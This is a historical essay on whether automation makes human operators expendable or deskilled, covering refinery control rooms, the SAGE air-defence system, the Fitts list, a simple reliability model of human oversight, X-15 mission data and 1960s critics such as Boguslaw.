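# Do automated systems make human operators expendable or deskilled? Arguments from the 1960s to the present

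## Operators, automation and the claims in dispute

An operator is a person who runs, monitors or corrects a technical system while it works, such as a refinery hand at a control panel, an airman at a radar console or a pilot. Automation is the use of a machine to do a task, including a mental one, that a person did or could do. Engineers and their critics have argued since the 1950s about what automation does to operators. Some engineers thought that people mostly slow a good machine down and introduce errors. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) quotes a 1961 commentator who said that automation freed machinery from the limits of the people running it. Critics such as the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the sociologist Robert Boguslaw saw danger in this view. The argument continues and now extends to the people who supervise AI.

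Much of the debate is hard to follow because people on both sides use "replaced" and "deskilled" to mean several different things. Examples from a single workplace, the control room of an oil refinery, are enough to show the differences.

### A control room before and after

A refinery turns crude oil into fuels in large units that run around the clock, and operators keep the temperatures, pressures, flows and levels where they should be. For decades they did this by walking the unit, reading gauges and turning valves. Oil & Gas Journal's *Texas alphaolefins plant switches to DCS* describes similar physical work at a chemical plant before it installed a computer control system. The operator opened sticky valves with a crowbar and checked the level in each reactor through a sight glass. A chart on the control-room wall listed the best charging times and fill rates, but the operators could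 not monitor events as they happened. On its best days the plant ran at about 75% of capacity, with a rework rate of about 30%.

Automation changed this work in stages. First, remote and automatic controls let an operator choose a value for a temperature or a flow, the "set point", which an instrument then maintained. *Process Computer Control Concepts* (1959) describes a further stage, in which a small computer in the control room reads the instruments directly and calculates figures that nobody could previously work out in time to use, such as heat balances, yields and rates of catalyst consumption. The operator uses these figures to reset the controls. According to the Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas*, Texaco gave a computer closed-loop control of one process at the refinery that same year, so the computer made the adjustments itself. Paper mills made the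 same change. In the Computer History Museum's *We’ve Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), a veteran of one paper company's process-control group recalls being "a bit spooked" when he first entered a control room where the knobs turned by themselves.

An operator in such a room mostly watches the automation. The rest of the job is takeover, which means taking control when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

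*Cat Crackers and Picket Lines* (Priest, 2018), a history of labour in the refineries of the US Gulf Coast, traces the new instruments back to the First World War but finds that managers did not conclude from them that many operators were redundant until the late 1950s. A strike at Shell then became a rough test of that view. In August 1962 some 5,200 workers walked out of three Shell complexes, in Illinois, Louisiana and Houston. Shell sent in supervisors, engineers, researchers, accountants and secretaries, gave them intensive safety training, and within three months had the refineries running close to capacity with half the usual number of people. A bulletin that Shell (1962) sent to its staff that October described the Louisiana refinery as already "steaming along at full capacity". Union officials suspected exaggeration. The Houston workers held out for almost a year, and after the dispute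 Shell cut about 890 jobs across the three sites.

This is weaker evidence that operators are expendable than it first appears, because the stand-ins worked twelve-hour shifts, seven days a week. If the regular staff worked about forty hours a week, half as many people working eighty-four supplied slightly more labour than before, at least while that schedule lasted. Many of the stand-ins were engineers and supervisors who already knew the plant. Half of the regular employees did some kind of maintenance, and a plant can presumably put some of that off for a few months. Shell showed that it could do without its union members for a year, but nobody tried running a unit with no one at the panel.

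### Air defence and systems engineering

The same question arose on a national scale in air defence, where engineers planned the machines and the crews together. This kind of work is called systems engineering, the design of machines, people and procedures as one system with a stated purpose. Cloutier and Pennotti, in *A Brief History of Systems Engineering*, trace the first known use of the term to a March 1950 lecture by Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The term may be slightly older, because a US Air Force committee with the phrase in its official name had begun meeting that January. By 1960 the field had a textbook and separate groups inside large companies, though in 1956 an engineer at General Motors had found no agreed definition of it.

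In 1957, E. W. Engstrom of the electronics company RCA reduced the systems engineering approach to two requirements: determine the objective, then consider every factor that bears on reaching it and how those factors relate. He included the "requirements and limitations" of the people who must use the equipment among these factors. This asks the engineer to fit the device to the person, but it also treats the person as one more element with a known weakness, which is what the critics disliked. The approach leads to function allocation, which means deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines. *(Brief) History of Systems Engineering*, from INCOSE, the field's professional body, credits the psychologist Paul Fitts with taking up that problem in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

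Air defence mattered to the new discipline because it was urgent, well funded and beyond what existing crews could do. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. American radars stood so far apart that a low-flying bomber could slip between them, and Air Defense Command's *The Birth of SAGE 1951-1958* records a claim at the time that the defences being built would stop at most five to thirty of every hundred attacking bombers. The physicist George Valley, who chaired the Air Force committee, had visited a radar station and found wartime equipment and operators with minimal instruction. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the committee proposed setting many radars close together and sending their signals to a central computer. In *ADSEC Final Report, 1950* (2014), a note on the declassification of the committee's report, the historian Paul Edwards remarks on the report's organism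 and machine metaphors.

The result was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Radars sent their reports over telephone lines to a building called a direction center. A computer there converted the reports to a single frame of reference, tracked every aircraft, and sent guidance to interceptors and missiles. The first of these computers began operating in July 1958, and the full network of 24 direction centers was in place in 1963. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* notes that the main threat had by then shifted from bombers to missiles.

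Although automated, each center needed more than a hundred Air Force officers and airmen, most of them at consoles wired to the computer. Everett, Zraket and Bennington, who helped build the system, give three reasons in *Sage*. People could relay the computer's output by telephone or radio, and they recognized certain patterns faster than the computers of the day. Most importantly, they made the tactical judgments, deciding who an aircraft belonged to and which weapons to commit against it. Operators called up displays and pressed keys to instruct the computer, and a small second screen could show why it had rejected an instruction.

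Today such a division of labour would count as human oversight, an arrangement in which a person can understand, check, correct or stop an automated system. But the SAGE officer judged the situation from a picture that the computer had already filtered and summarized, and had little else to check it against, a weakness that recurs in the later debate. This invites automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, including when the output is wrong. The builders' description includes no measurements of how often SAGE crews did this.

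### Cybernation

By 1962 the subject had reached a wider public. Hong reports that American manufacturers were using seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. The social scientist Donald Michael (1962) wrote *Cybernation* for a think tank called the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions. He distinguished "automation", which usually meant machines that sense and move, from "computers", which meant machines that perform logical and decision-making tasks. He coined "cybernation" to cover both, from Wiener's "cybernetics", the study of communication and control in people and machines. His example of the middle ground was an oil refinery, where a computer interprets data about a process and controls the process accordingly. "Cybernation" has since dropped out of use, and "automation" now covers both classes.

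Two other points in the report have held up better. The first, from the consultant John Diebold, is that automation means rethinking a whole process rather than replacing each worker with a machine. Michael explained that builders would automate housebuilding by redesigning the house so that it needed no bricklaying, not by inventing a mechanical bricklayer. An operator's task can therefore disappear even if no machine has ever done it as well as the operator.

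Michael observed that a smaller staff spares managers over-long coffee breaks, union negotiations, human errors and indifference. This list mixes different reasons for wanting fewer employees. Errors are a reason to doubt that operators help the system work, while union negotiations are a reason to want to remove them even if they do. Priest's history similarly presents the "substitution of capital for labor, or the deskilling of the workforce" as a single development, although replacing workers and lowering the skill of their jobs can each happen alone.

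### Six claims

Suppose a crew runs a refinery unit by hand. Without the crew, the unit would run badly and the owner would lose money. The work takes skill, which the experienced operators have and the apprentices are learning. Each shift has its own way of doing things. None of the six claims in the dispute is true of this unit. Each case below differs from it in only one way.

Suppose an automatic controller could run a unit as well as its crew does, but a union contract required the company to leave it switched off. The crew would be expendable in the technical sense, since removing them would not make the system work worse. But removing them would still cause a strike, and they would still practise a skilled trade every day. Refinery managers in the 1950s made a similar complaint, calling contractual job definitions "featherbedding", meaning rules that keep surplus employees on the payroll.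 Some workers answered that an operator could not always do a tradesman's job.

If the controller were removed and fuel prices fell until the crew's wages exceeded everything their care brought in, the unit would run worse without them, but the owner would lose nothing by sending them home. They would be expendable only in the economic sense. How easily a plant reaches that point depends on what mistakes cost. One estimate at the Texas chemical plant put the cost of a reactor out of service at $100,000 a day, so an operator who prevented one such day a year probably earned a year's wages. Offices had a different experience from refineries. *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, a chapter of computing history, recounts that computers displaced workers on a large scale in only a small number of occupations, although *Fortune* magazine had written in the 1950s of "office robots"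 that would "eliminate the human element".

Job deskilling is a reduction in the skill a job requires, whoever holds it. In 1974, Harry Braverman made the classic case that managers deskill jobs deliberately. In the imaginary unit, a machine could take over all the fine adjustment and leave the crew only the simple but essential duty of closing a valve by hand when a lamp lights. The job would then need little skill, though the plant could not run without someone to do it. The crew could still keep their own skills, and the apprentices could learn them, if they all spent alternate weeks on an older unit.

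Evidence from real control rooms is mixed on this claim. An operator on strike in Houston complained that several jobs had been combined into one, so that "you just have to work more things, do more things." Many refineries also introduced a "universal mechanic" to do work that several trades had shared. There were fewer jobs, and some of them had become broader. In paper mills, the kind of skill changed. Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* summarizes Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study, in which workers who had known the process by feeling and smelling the pulp had to learn to understand it from patterns of data on a screen. Whether that is less skill depends on how one weighs the old skill against the new.

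Skill decay is a person's loss, through lack of practice, of a skill they once had. Suppose an automatic controller handles everything except its own breakdowns, when the crew must take over by hand. The job still demands the old skill in full, but only on a few days a year. After two quiet years, experienced operators may have lost the skill, while apprentices fresh from a training unit have it. The plant still depends on its crew as much as ever, a situation that Lisanne Bainbridge made famous in 1983. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review of Zuboff's book, mentions mill operators who had come to rely completely on the computer and could not recognize a real problem on the floor unless it showed up on their screens. Their skill may have decayed, but it is equally possible that some of them never had it.

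Skill formation is the process by which newcomers learn a skill. An owner can end it without changing any machines, by keeping the current crew in daily practice at the valves but taking no more apprentices. Something like this happened at Shell's Houston complex. Texas Monthly's *Labor Pains* reports that the company cut the workforce there from 3,000 to 1,500 by 1963. The union protected seniority, so most of those who left were young. By 1970, more than half of all US refinery workers were between 50 and 55. Age doesn't measure skill, but with a workforce this old, few young people were in the control room to learn from the older ones.

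The last claim is about conformity, which means people's behaviour or thinking becoming more alike because a system rewards or requires it. If every shift gets the same computed guides and a bonus for following them, all the shifts will soon run the unit the same way. The operators may be as skilled and as necessary as before, and the unit may run better as a result.

Several of the claims often hold at once, but the harm described by one can depend on whether another is true. If operators are expendable in the technical sense, meaning that the system would work as well without them, the decay of their skill harms them but not the system. A critic who argues that a control room's operators are expendable and also that their loss of skill endangers the plant therefore has to say which tasks each claim concerns.

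### Names and dates

- 1951: Paul Fitts, the "Fitts list"
- 1958: SAGE, first computer in operation
- 1960: Norbert Wiener, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"
- 1962: Donald Michael, *Cybernation*
- 1964: Lewis Mumford, "Authoritarian and Democratic Technics"
- 1965: Robert Boguslaw, *The New Utopians*
- 1974: Harry Braverman, *Labor and Monopoly Capital*
- 1983: Lisanne Bainbridge, "Ironies of Automation"
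- 1988: Shoshana Zuboff, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*
- 1997: Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, "Humans and Automation"
- 2024: European Union, AI Act
- 2026: human oversight of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own

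## How designers decide whether a person makes a system more reliable

To find out whether a particular system would work as well without its operator, an engineer has to compare the person and the machine on the same scale, which requires describing the person in machine terms.

Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, developed a model of the human operator during the Second World War by studying people tracking a moving target with a hand control. His paper, published in 1948, three years after his death, divides the person into four parts connected in a chain. A sensor registers the gap between the gunsight and the target. A computer uses past experience to work out a movement that should close the gap. An amplifier, made of nerve endings and muscle, turns the computer's weak signal into force, and a linkage of bones and joints applies the force to the control. An engineer can measure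 the delay and error in such a chain and include the chain in the same equations as a motor. Fitts, then at the Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory, also treated the operator as a link in a control system when he wrote about the design of controls.

Craik's description helps a designer fit a gunsight to a gunner because it shows where the delays arise. It also suggests that any device with the same inputs and outputs but a shorter delay could replace the gunner.

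### The Fitts list

In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board was planning a new air traffic control system and wanted to know what research on people it should fund. Ten psychologists answered in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951), which Fitts edited. They sketched four arrangements, ranging from fully automatic control to control by people with better displays and computers. To help choose among them, they compared what people and machines did well. Their eleven comparisons became known as the Fitts list.

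| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting fast and applying great force with precision |
| Recognizing patterns in what they see or hear | Routine, repetitive work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly and then wiping it |
| Keeping a large store of memories for years and recalling the relevant ones | Deduction, including calculation |
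| Induction, or reaching general principles from particular cases | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

The human eye can detect the flare of a match fifteen miles away on a dark night, or a wire a sixteenth of an inch thick against a clear sky at a quarter of a mile. As evidence that machines react faster, the report cites an experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then uncovered their eyes and asked them to level the aircraft. Pilots who could see only their instruments took an average of 1.55 seconds to start moving the controls, and those who could see the ground took 1.35 seconds, both much longer than an autopilot would have taken.

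The 1951 report included caveats about its list that later users often forgot. It compared people with the machines of the time and said that nobody could foresee what engineers would build. It also expressed doubt that performance on an ordinary day was a sufficient guide. Automatic telephone exchanges had failed completely under the load of calls that follows a disaster, when, in the opinion of informed people, human operators would have put at least some calls through. The report acknowledged that its information on overload was sketchy. But if it was right, an average reliability figure can hide the days when a human operator is most useful.

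They were more definite about safety. They did not want it to depend mainly on human alertness, because machines can carry out specific functions with fewer errors than people. They proposed equipment that would make it impossible for a controller to break a basic rule, for example by assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. This reversed the usual plan by having machines monitor people. The proposal would block certain human errors but leave the controller to make the other decisions. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, warned in his foreword that not everyone would agree and suggested settling the matter by experiment.

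By the 1960s some engineers had made the comparison a rule of design. In *Man as a Control Element in Space Systems*, Grose (1967) wanted people to perform only functions at which they were clearly superior, and excluded them from whatever machines did more reliably. Under this rule, designers had to justify including a person. Grose nevertheless listed five human characteristics that spacecraft control required and no known or planned machine could match, and he complained that designers had treated the person's role as an afterthought.

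### The arithmetic of adding a person

A rule like Grose's compares a person and a machine doing the same task. But in many automated systems, the machine does the task while a person watches and can step in. The person may be much worse at the task than the machine and still improve the result if they catch enough of its failures. They may also interfere when nothing is wrong.

A simple model covers both possibilities. Let *r* be the chance that the machine is right, *s* the chance that the person rescues a failure, and *f* the chance that the person spoils a correct result. The reliability of the two together is

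r(1 − f) + (1 − r)s

The first term is the share of results that the machine got right and the person left alone. The second is the share that the machine got wrong and the person corrected. Without the person, the reliability is *r*, so the person helps only if (1 − *r*)*s* is greater than *rf*, meaning that the person corrects more results than they spoil.

In an example with invented numbers, a person corrects seven in ten failures (s = 0.7), spoils one in a thousand correct results (f = 0.001), and works beside two different machines for a million operations each.

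| Per million operations | Machine right 99% of the time | Machine right 99.99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without the person | 10,000 | 100 |
| Failures the person rescues | 7,000 | 70 |
| Correct results the person spoils | 990 | 1,000 |
| Failures with the person | 3,990 | 1,030 |
| Reliability with the person | 0.9960 | 0.9990 |

Adding the person to the first machine cuts failures by more than half. Adding the same person, with the same skill and care, to the second machine multiplies failures by ten, because the better machine makes very few errors for the person to correct and produces many correct results that the person can spoil. With these values of *s* and *f*, the person causes more failures than they prevent once the machine is right more than about 99.86% of the time. This is the strongest form of the engineering case for removing operators, and it does not assume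 that they are careless.

This comparison assumes that all errors cause the same loss. Suppose instead that a spoiled result is a needless shutdown, with a loss of one unit, and a missed failure is a fire, with a loss of twenty. In a million operations, the second machine working alone has 100 fires, for a loss of 2,000 units. With the person there are 30 fires and 1,000 needless shutdowns, for a loss of 600 plus 1,000, or 1,600 units, so the person is worth having. This holds whenever a missed failure is more than about fourteen times as bad as a spoiled result. Two engineers can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the operator, if only one of them weighs errors by the loss they cause. A spoiled result can also be worse than a missed failure, as when a pilot with one failed engine shuts down the healthy one.

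The model treats *r*, *s* and *f* as fixed and independent, but a more reliable machine will probably lower *s*, partly because the remaining failures are unusual and partly because the operator gets less practice. A broken sensor can mislead both the operator and the automatic controller, in which case the rescue rate for that failure may be close to zero. The model also omits learning. An operator who works out why a pump tripped can prevent the next trip, which improves the machine itself. Finally, an owner who removes the operator may install a second machine instead, so the relevant comparison may be between the operator and a backup machine.

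The numbers are also hard to get. An investigator may write a report when an operator misses a failure, but probably nobody writes one when an operator prevents an accident by turning a valve. Accident records alone will therefore make people look less reliable than they are.

### Counting the missions a pilot saved

In 1961, designers of the first spacecraft were arguing, largely from intuition, about whether to include a pilot. NASA's *Research-Airplane-Committee Report on Conference on the Progress of the X-15 Project*, published that year, includes a study that tried to count rescues that might otherwise go unnoticed. The X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that a B-52 bomber carried aloft and released. Robert Nagel of the Air Force Flight Test Center went through flight files, pilots' reports and engineers' notebooks for all 76 flights up to the start of November 1961. For each problem,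 he recorded what the pilot and the aircraft's backup systems did, then judged what would have happened without the pilot, the backup systems or both.

Nagel's rules mostly worked against the pilot. He gave the pilot no credit for noticing a fault that something else would definitely have caught. He imagined the unmanned X-15 as the same aircraft with a fairly simple automatic guidance system in place of the pilot, and assumed this system never failed. He defined backups broadly, as duplicated equipment, emergency provisions and devices that fail safely.

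The B-52 released the X-15 on 44 of the flights, and 43 of those succeeded. Nagel's estimates for the other arrangements were much lower.

| Arrangement | Successful missions out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Pilot and backups (what actually flew) | 43 |
| Pilot, no backups | 24 |
| Backups, no pilot | 20 |
| Neither | 19 |

The programme had lost no aircraft by then. Nagel estimated that an X-15 with neither pilot nor backups would have crashed 13 times.

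The number of missions the pilot saved depended on whether the aircraft had backups. Adding a pilot raises the number of successful missions by five in an aircraft without backups (from 19 to 24) and by 23 in an aircraft with them (from 20 to 43). Eighteen of the successes needed both the pilot and the backups. Problems tended to occur together, and Nagel counted 47 separate incidents on the 25 flights that had any. The pilot also depended on automatic equipment to fly the aircraft. Joseph Walker, one of the X-15's pilots, told the same conference that without automatic roll and yaw damping the aircraft was extremely difficult to control when its nose was high relative to its path.

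A designer who wanted to remove the pilot from this aircraft and change nothing else would have to compare 43 successes with the pilot to 20 without. In the model's terms, the machine was right about 45% of the time, and the pilot rescued 23 of its 24 failures. No rate of human error could have made such a pilot harmful overall, because the pilot could have spoiled at most 20 machine successes, fewer than the 23 failures rescued.

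Nagel also looked for harm done by having a pilot and backups. Another 30 flights ended before release, and the pilot or the backups were at least partly responsible for 16 of these. Ten of the 16 had other problems too, which left six missions lost through having a pilot and backups, against 24 gained. A separate paper in the NASA report describes one flight that people ended needlessly. The pilot of an escort plane saw fluid coming from a drain on the X-15 and took it for peroxide from an auxiliary power unit. The usual remedy was to work the valve, so the crew shut the unit down. They restarted it too early in the sequence, felt "serious vibrations" and aborted the flight. The fluid turned out to be a small, harmless leak of liquid oxygen, and the only explanation found for the vibrations was rough air.

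Only the 43 in the table was observed. The other three figures are one engineer's judgments about flights that never took place, and his employer helped to fly the aircraft. The figure of 20 is probably too low for a plane designed from the start to fly unmanned, because its engineers would have automated some of the jobs that a piloted plane can leave to the pilot. But the assumption of perfect automatic guidance raises the figure, and there is no way to know which error is larger.

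Nagel had a rough check from a separate Boeing study of the first 60 flights of the Bomarc, an unmanned anti-aircraft missile. Boeing estimated how many would have succeeded with a pilot and backups on board. The actual Bomarc succeeded 43% of the time, and Boeing estimated 97% for a piloted version. The actual X-15 succeeded 98% of the time, and Nagel estimated 43% for an unmanned version. The match is impressive, though half of the figures are estimates and the two vehicles had quite different jobs.

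The Mercury capsules that carried the first Americans into orbit provide an example for each side. In May 1963 Gordon Cooper steered his capsule through re-entry by hand after the automatic controls failed, and landed close to the recovery ship. A year earlier Scott Carpenter had landed about 250 miles past his target, partly because his capsule was pointing the wrong way when the braking rockets fired.

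All of this evidence comes from experimental machines that failed often. It settles whether a person adds reliability to a machine that is right 45% of the time, but it is little help in judging one that is right 99.99% of the time, where the case for removing the person is strongest.

### Complementary or comparable?

The X-15's 18 shared successes fit an argument that the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan published in 1963. Jordan complained that ten years of research had produced no adequate method for dividing functions between people and machines, and concluded that researchers were asking the wrong question. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, quote him as granting that the facts in every version of the list were "all correct". He objected to comparing people with machines because an engineer can only do so by describing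 the task in machine terms. Once the description is exact enough, somebody can build a machine to fit it, and that machine will usually outperform the person. Engineers who accept the comparison therefore accept, sooner or later, a policy of designing people out.

Jordan instead treated people and machines as complementary. An automated system needs both the consistency that people lack and the flexibility that machines lack, and the designer's job is to work out how people and machines can support each other.

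Fitts had seen the same difficulty a year earlier. De Winter and Dodou quote him as writing that if nobody can build a machine to match a person at some function, this "simply indicates our ignorance" of psychology. They think the paradox fails, because the 1951 list credited people with abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as induction. That answer was fair in 1951 but is weak now that machines learn general patterns from examples. It always depended on engineers not finding a way to mechanize those abilities.

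Jordan's argument rules out scoring the pilot and the autopilot separately and keeping the one that scores higher. But some comparison is still needed, because somebody has to decide whether to pay for a pilot, and knowing that the pilot and autopilot are complementary doesn't help with that decision. His objection doesn't apply to the comparison of 43 missions with 20, because it compares one whole system with another.

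Alphonse Chapanis, who co-wrote the 1951 report with nine others, published a milder criticism in 1965. He thought general comparisons were often wrong about specific cases. People may be better at recognizing patterns on average, for example, but not with a particular radar screen and detector. He added that it often doesn't matter which component is better, since either may be good enough, and that general lists don't account for trade-offs with cost, weight or availability. He also thought the division of work depends partly on social and economic values, which reaction-time tests can't measure. De Winter and Dodou cite his paper and several others for what the list leaves out, including fatigue, motivation, learning and differences between individuals.

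Unlike Jordan's argument, these objections still allow people and machines to be compared within a particular system. An engineer following Chapanis would measure how often the operators in one control room rescue results and how often they spoil them, and would ignore general claims about people. The "good enough" standard allows a designer to leave a task with an operator who does it slightly worse than a machine would, perhaps because the rest of the job makes little sense without it. But it also allows an owner to install a cheap machine that does the task slightly worse than the operator did.

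### When the machine changes the work

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject an assumption behind both the list and the formula, that a designer can swap a machine for a person in one task without changing anything else. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for Fitts-type lists.) They argue that the important effects of automation are qualitative. New automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, and a count of who does what misses these effects. They want designers to ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

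The model can illustrate this objection, again with invented numbers. The person from the earlier table, working with a machine that is right 99% of the time, achieves a reliability of 0.9960. Replacing the machine with one that is right 99.9% of the time would raise this to 0.9987 if nothing else changed. But suppose the new machine has several modes that look alike on the screen. Operators now rescue only two failures in ten, and because they sometimes misread the mode, they spoil four correct results in a thousand. Reliability falls to 0.9952, lower than with the old machine, even though the new one fails a tenth as often.

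In the same example, however, the new machine working alone would score 0.9990, which is better than either pairing, so the result does not necessarily favour keeping the operator. Dekker and Woods would presumably reply that the confusing modes are at fault and that the owner should fix those first, which is good advice when they can be fixed at a reasonable price. Their argument shows that a designer can't predict the effect of automation from the old values of *s* and *f*, but not whether the new values will be higher or lower.

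Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, go further and object to treating the person as a component at all. They argue that the whole discipline of human factors has regarded variation in what people do as a defect, and has tried to reduce it through training, procedures, design and automation. They consider this variation indispensable, because designers never fully foresee the conditions in which people will use their systems, and somebody has to adjust to the conditions they missed.

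Their best example comes from an earlier study of operating theatres. Anaesthetic teams had received a new monitoring system for patients on heart-lung bypass, but its standard displays did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors and called up a particular window. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen, though it never appeared without this preparation. Any measurement of the monitor's reliability in use would therefore have included the technicians' work. In the model, some of the *r* that a designer credits to the machine may come from the people the designer is thinking of removing.

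The example also casts doubt on whether a manager can reduce human error without affecting anything else. The same freedom often lets an operator spoil a good result or rescue a bad one. A rule against departing from procedure may lower both *f* and *s*, and whether it makes the system more reliable depends on how often the procedure is wrong. Hollnagel and Dekker mostly describe cases in which people's adjustments helped and don't count those in which adjustments did harm, so they have shown that some variation is valuable, but not how much. They do accept that variation has to stay within limits.

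Their account of the origins of the field is less reliable. They write that comparisons between people and machines were rarely to people's advantage, but the 1951 list gives people six of its eleven entries. They also quote Fitts as regretting that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself", and take this as the founding aim of the discipline. The words actually come from a nineteenth-century mechanics textbook. Viteles quoted them in his foreword to the 1951 report as an example of an outlook that psychologists had begun to abandon in favour of fitting machines to people. The same foreword passes on a reviewer's warning against "exclusive use of the 'machine' model" of human behaviour, so Fitts and his colleagues knew about that danger, though people who later copied their list may not have.

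### What designers do in practice

The list has survived six decades of criticism. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review that found it and its variants were still the most widely used technique for function allocation. They explain its survival by judging it as a scientific theory, on grounds such as plausibility, simplicity and generality. In their view, it captures the main regularity of automation, that functions go to machines when machines perform them better. More detailed methods are more precise but apply to fewer situations. One of them calculates how long a car should wait between messages to its driver from the driver's age, the speed and the curve of the road, and de Winter and Dodou doubt that the calculation holds outside the laboratory. They also complain that engineers cannot use theories of complementarity to decide whether to automate a given function, and that these theories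 are hard to prove wrong.

The last complaint is fair, but it also applies to the list. De Winter and Dodou count speed, power, precision and cost as kinds of better performance. That definition is so wide that almost any decision to automate will seem to show that the machine is better at something. The list may therefore be a poor way to make these decisions, even if it describes them well afterwards.

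Some evidence suggests that designers seldom allocated functions between people and machines deliberately. In the early 1980s, Price and Pulliam's *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems* reported on a study of the histories of recent US defence projects. Defence Department regulations required designers to allocate functions as a step in the process, but the researchers could not find one project in which anyone had done it systematically for the whole system. This is compatible with the popularity of the list, since an engineer can consult it about one function at a time without considering the job the operator ends up with.

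Price and Pulliam proposed a procedure for nuclear power plant control rooms that tries to correct this. The design team first assigns the functions that leave no choice. A machine gets the work if regulations require it, if the place is too dangerous for people, or if the response must be faster than a person can manage. A person gets work that involves developing a strategy or deciding what an event means. Many functions could still go to either, and the team divides these by judgment, using some data on human performance. The team then checks whether a person could do everything assigned to the operator, and whether an operator would find the job coherent and acceptable. If not, the team divides the work again.

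The two authors presented this as a method still under development. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine*, Cummings (2014) saw little progress in balancing functions between people and computers more than sixty years after researchers had recognized the problem. When nobody decides how to divide the work, the operator tends to get whatever the engineers could not automate. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider noticed this as early as 1960 in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, remarking that machines had once extended the operator's arm and eye, but that in some new systems the people who remained were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it.

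## The 1960s critics of treating people as system components

Licklider described people who had ended up serving the machine, while the sociologist Robert Boguslaw thought designers were actively looking for systems in which people had less to do. He argued this in *The New Utopians* (1965), a book about the people who plan large systems of machines, procedures and operators. The book reached at least some of these planners, since Maynard Shelly reviewed it that year in *Naval Research Logistics Quarterly*, a journal of military supply research.

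The title compares these designers with earlier planners of perfect societies. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) describes one such plan, by the French reformer Henri de Saint-Simon. Two hundred engineers, with a few poets, painters, architects and musicians, would draw up a programme for all of France. Mathematicians and scientists would judge it, and industrialists would carry it out. Most people would have had no vote, but Saint-Simon was still planning for a whole population. The new utopians plan with computer hardware and procedures. According to *Ultima Laputa* (McLuhan and Nevitt, 1972), the charge against them is that they are concerned with "non-people" and with substitutes for people. The solutions these designers want increasingly call for "decreases in the number and in the scope of responsibility of human beings" in the system.

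### Fewer people and smaller jobs

A company that cuts operators by combining jobs may leave each remaining operator with more to look after, as the Houston striker complained. A plant could also keep every operator and take away most of their decisions. Boguslaw's claim therefore needs separate evidence about the number of operators and the scope of their responsibility.

The historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) gives good evidence that computers took over decisions. It traces how far refineries moved from computers that advised operators to computers that made the adjustments themselves. By 1964 the petroleum-refining industry had about a hundred digital computers in use or on order. By the end of the decade, a plant considered modern ran 70 or 80 percent of its operations with the computer connected directly to the valves. In those operations, the operator no longer decided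 whether to take the computer's advice.

This figure counts operations, so it doesn't show how many people worked in the control room or how much work the remaining 20 or 30 percent involved. Noble adds that the connected systems were hard to adapt when a plant changed, and in the 1970s engineers began designing new plants to suit the computer.

Boguslaw was also right about how designers talked. Operations research, the mathematical study of military and industrial operations, began during the Second World War. One of its leaders, the physicist Philip Morse, wanted experiments that would simulate a whole operation "with all its human and mechanical parts". An Air Force colonel called SAGE "a servomechanism spread over an area comparable to the whole American continent". A servomechanism is a device that corrects itself by measuring its own results, as a thermostat does.

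But this language is a poor guide to what the designers built. The colonel's servomechanism still left tactical judgments to its crews. Including people in a model also doesn't imply a wish to remove them. Morse gave a battalion of soldiers as an example of what his field studied, and a model of a battalion would be useless without the soldiers. The talk of human parts shows only that designers were willing to describe people and equipment in the same terms. To show that designers wanted fewer people, a critic would need to look at their decisions, such as whether to advise an operator or bypass one when both were possible.

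Winner doubted that Boguslaw was a critic at all. In his only sentence on the book, he calls it lavish praise of systems analysts "under the guise of warning the public" about them. He thought writers on rule by experts often express wholehearted approval in the form of a stern warning, since readers remember the new power and forget the warning. The sentence about reducing the number and responsibility of human beings could indeed appear unchanged in a computer company's brochure, but Boguslaw's description of the designers could be correct whether or not he admired them.

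Later writers used his criticism in different ways. McLuhan and Nevitt treated the charge as a warning and put it under a heading about men as "faceless tentacles of computers", which goes well beyond a claim about staffing and responsibility. *(Still) Striving for Utopia* (2000) returns to a criticism then more than thirty years old, that software designers wanted solutions free from human imperfection and the need for human involvement. It blames this ambition for much of the poor performance of digital systems. This claim is harder to support, because software also disappoints users when it is late, cheaply made or badly tested, and designers with no wish to remove anyone could produce the same faults.

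### Who gets to decide

Boguslaw also argued that even designers who have nothing against operators hold power over them. A designer decides in advance which events a system will register and which responses it will accept, and the operator chooses among those responses. Choices about what matters, which people used to make and could argue about, become technical specifications.

Suppose a pump fails in a refinery unit that the crew runs by hand. The operator can slow the feed, start the spare pump, shut the unit down, or telephone the next unit and ask the crew there to hold back its flow for ten minutes. A new computer console has buttons for only the first three, because nobody told the designer about the telephone calls. The operator can still call, but the computer will keep calculating as if the flow had not changed, and may work against the arrangement.

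Cooley (1987), in *Human Centred Systems*, describes HARNESS, a program for architects that treated a building as a route for moving around. The architect could place architectural elements along the route on a screen, but only those from a fixed set stored in the program. Cooley, a hostile critic with an engineer's outlook, compares this to a sophisticated Lego set. The architects still made choices, probably hard ones, but whoever compiled the set had already made the larger choice of what a building could consist of.

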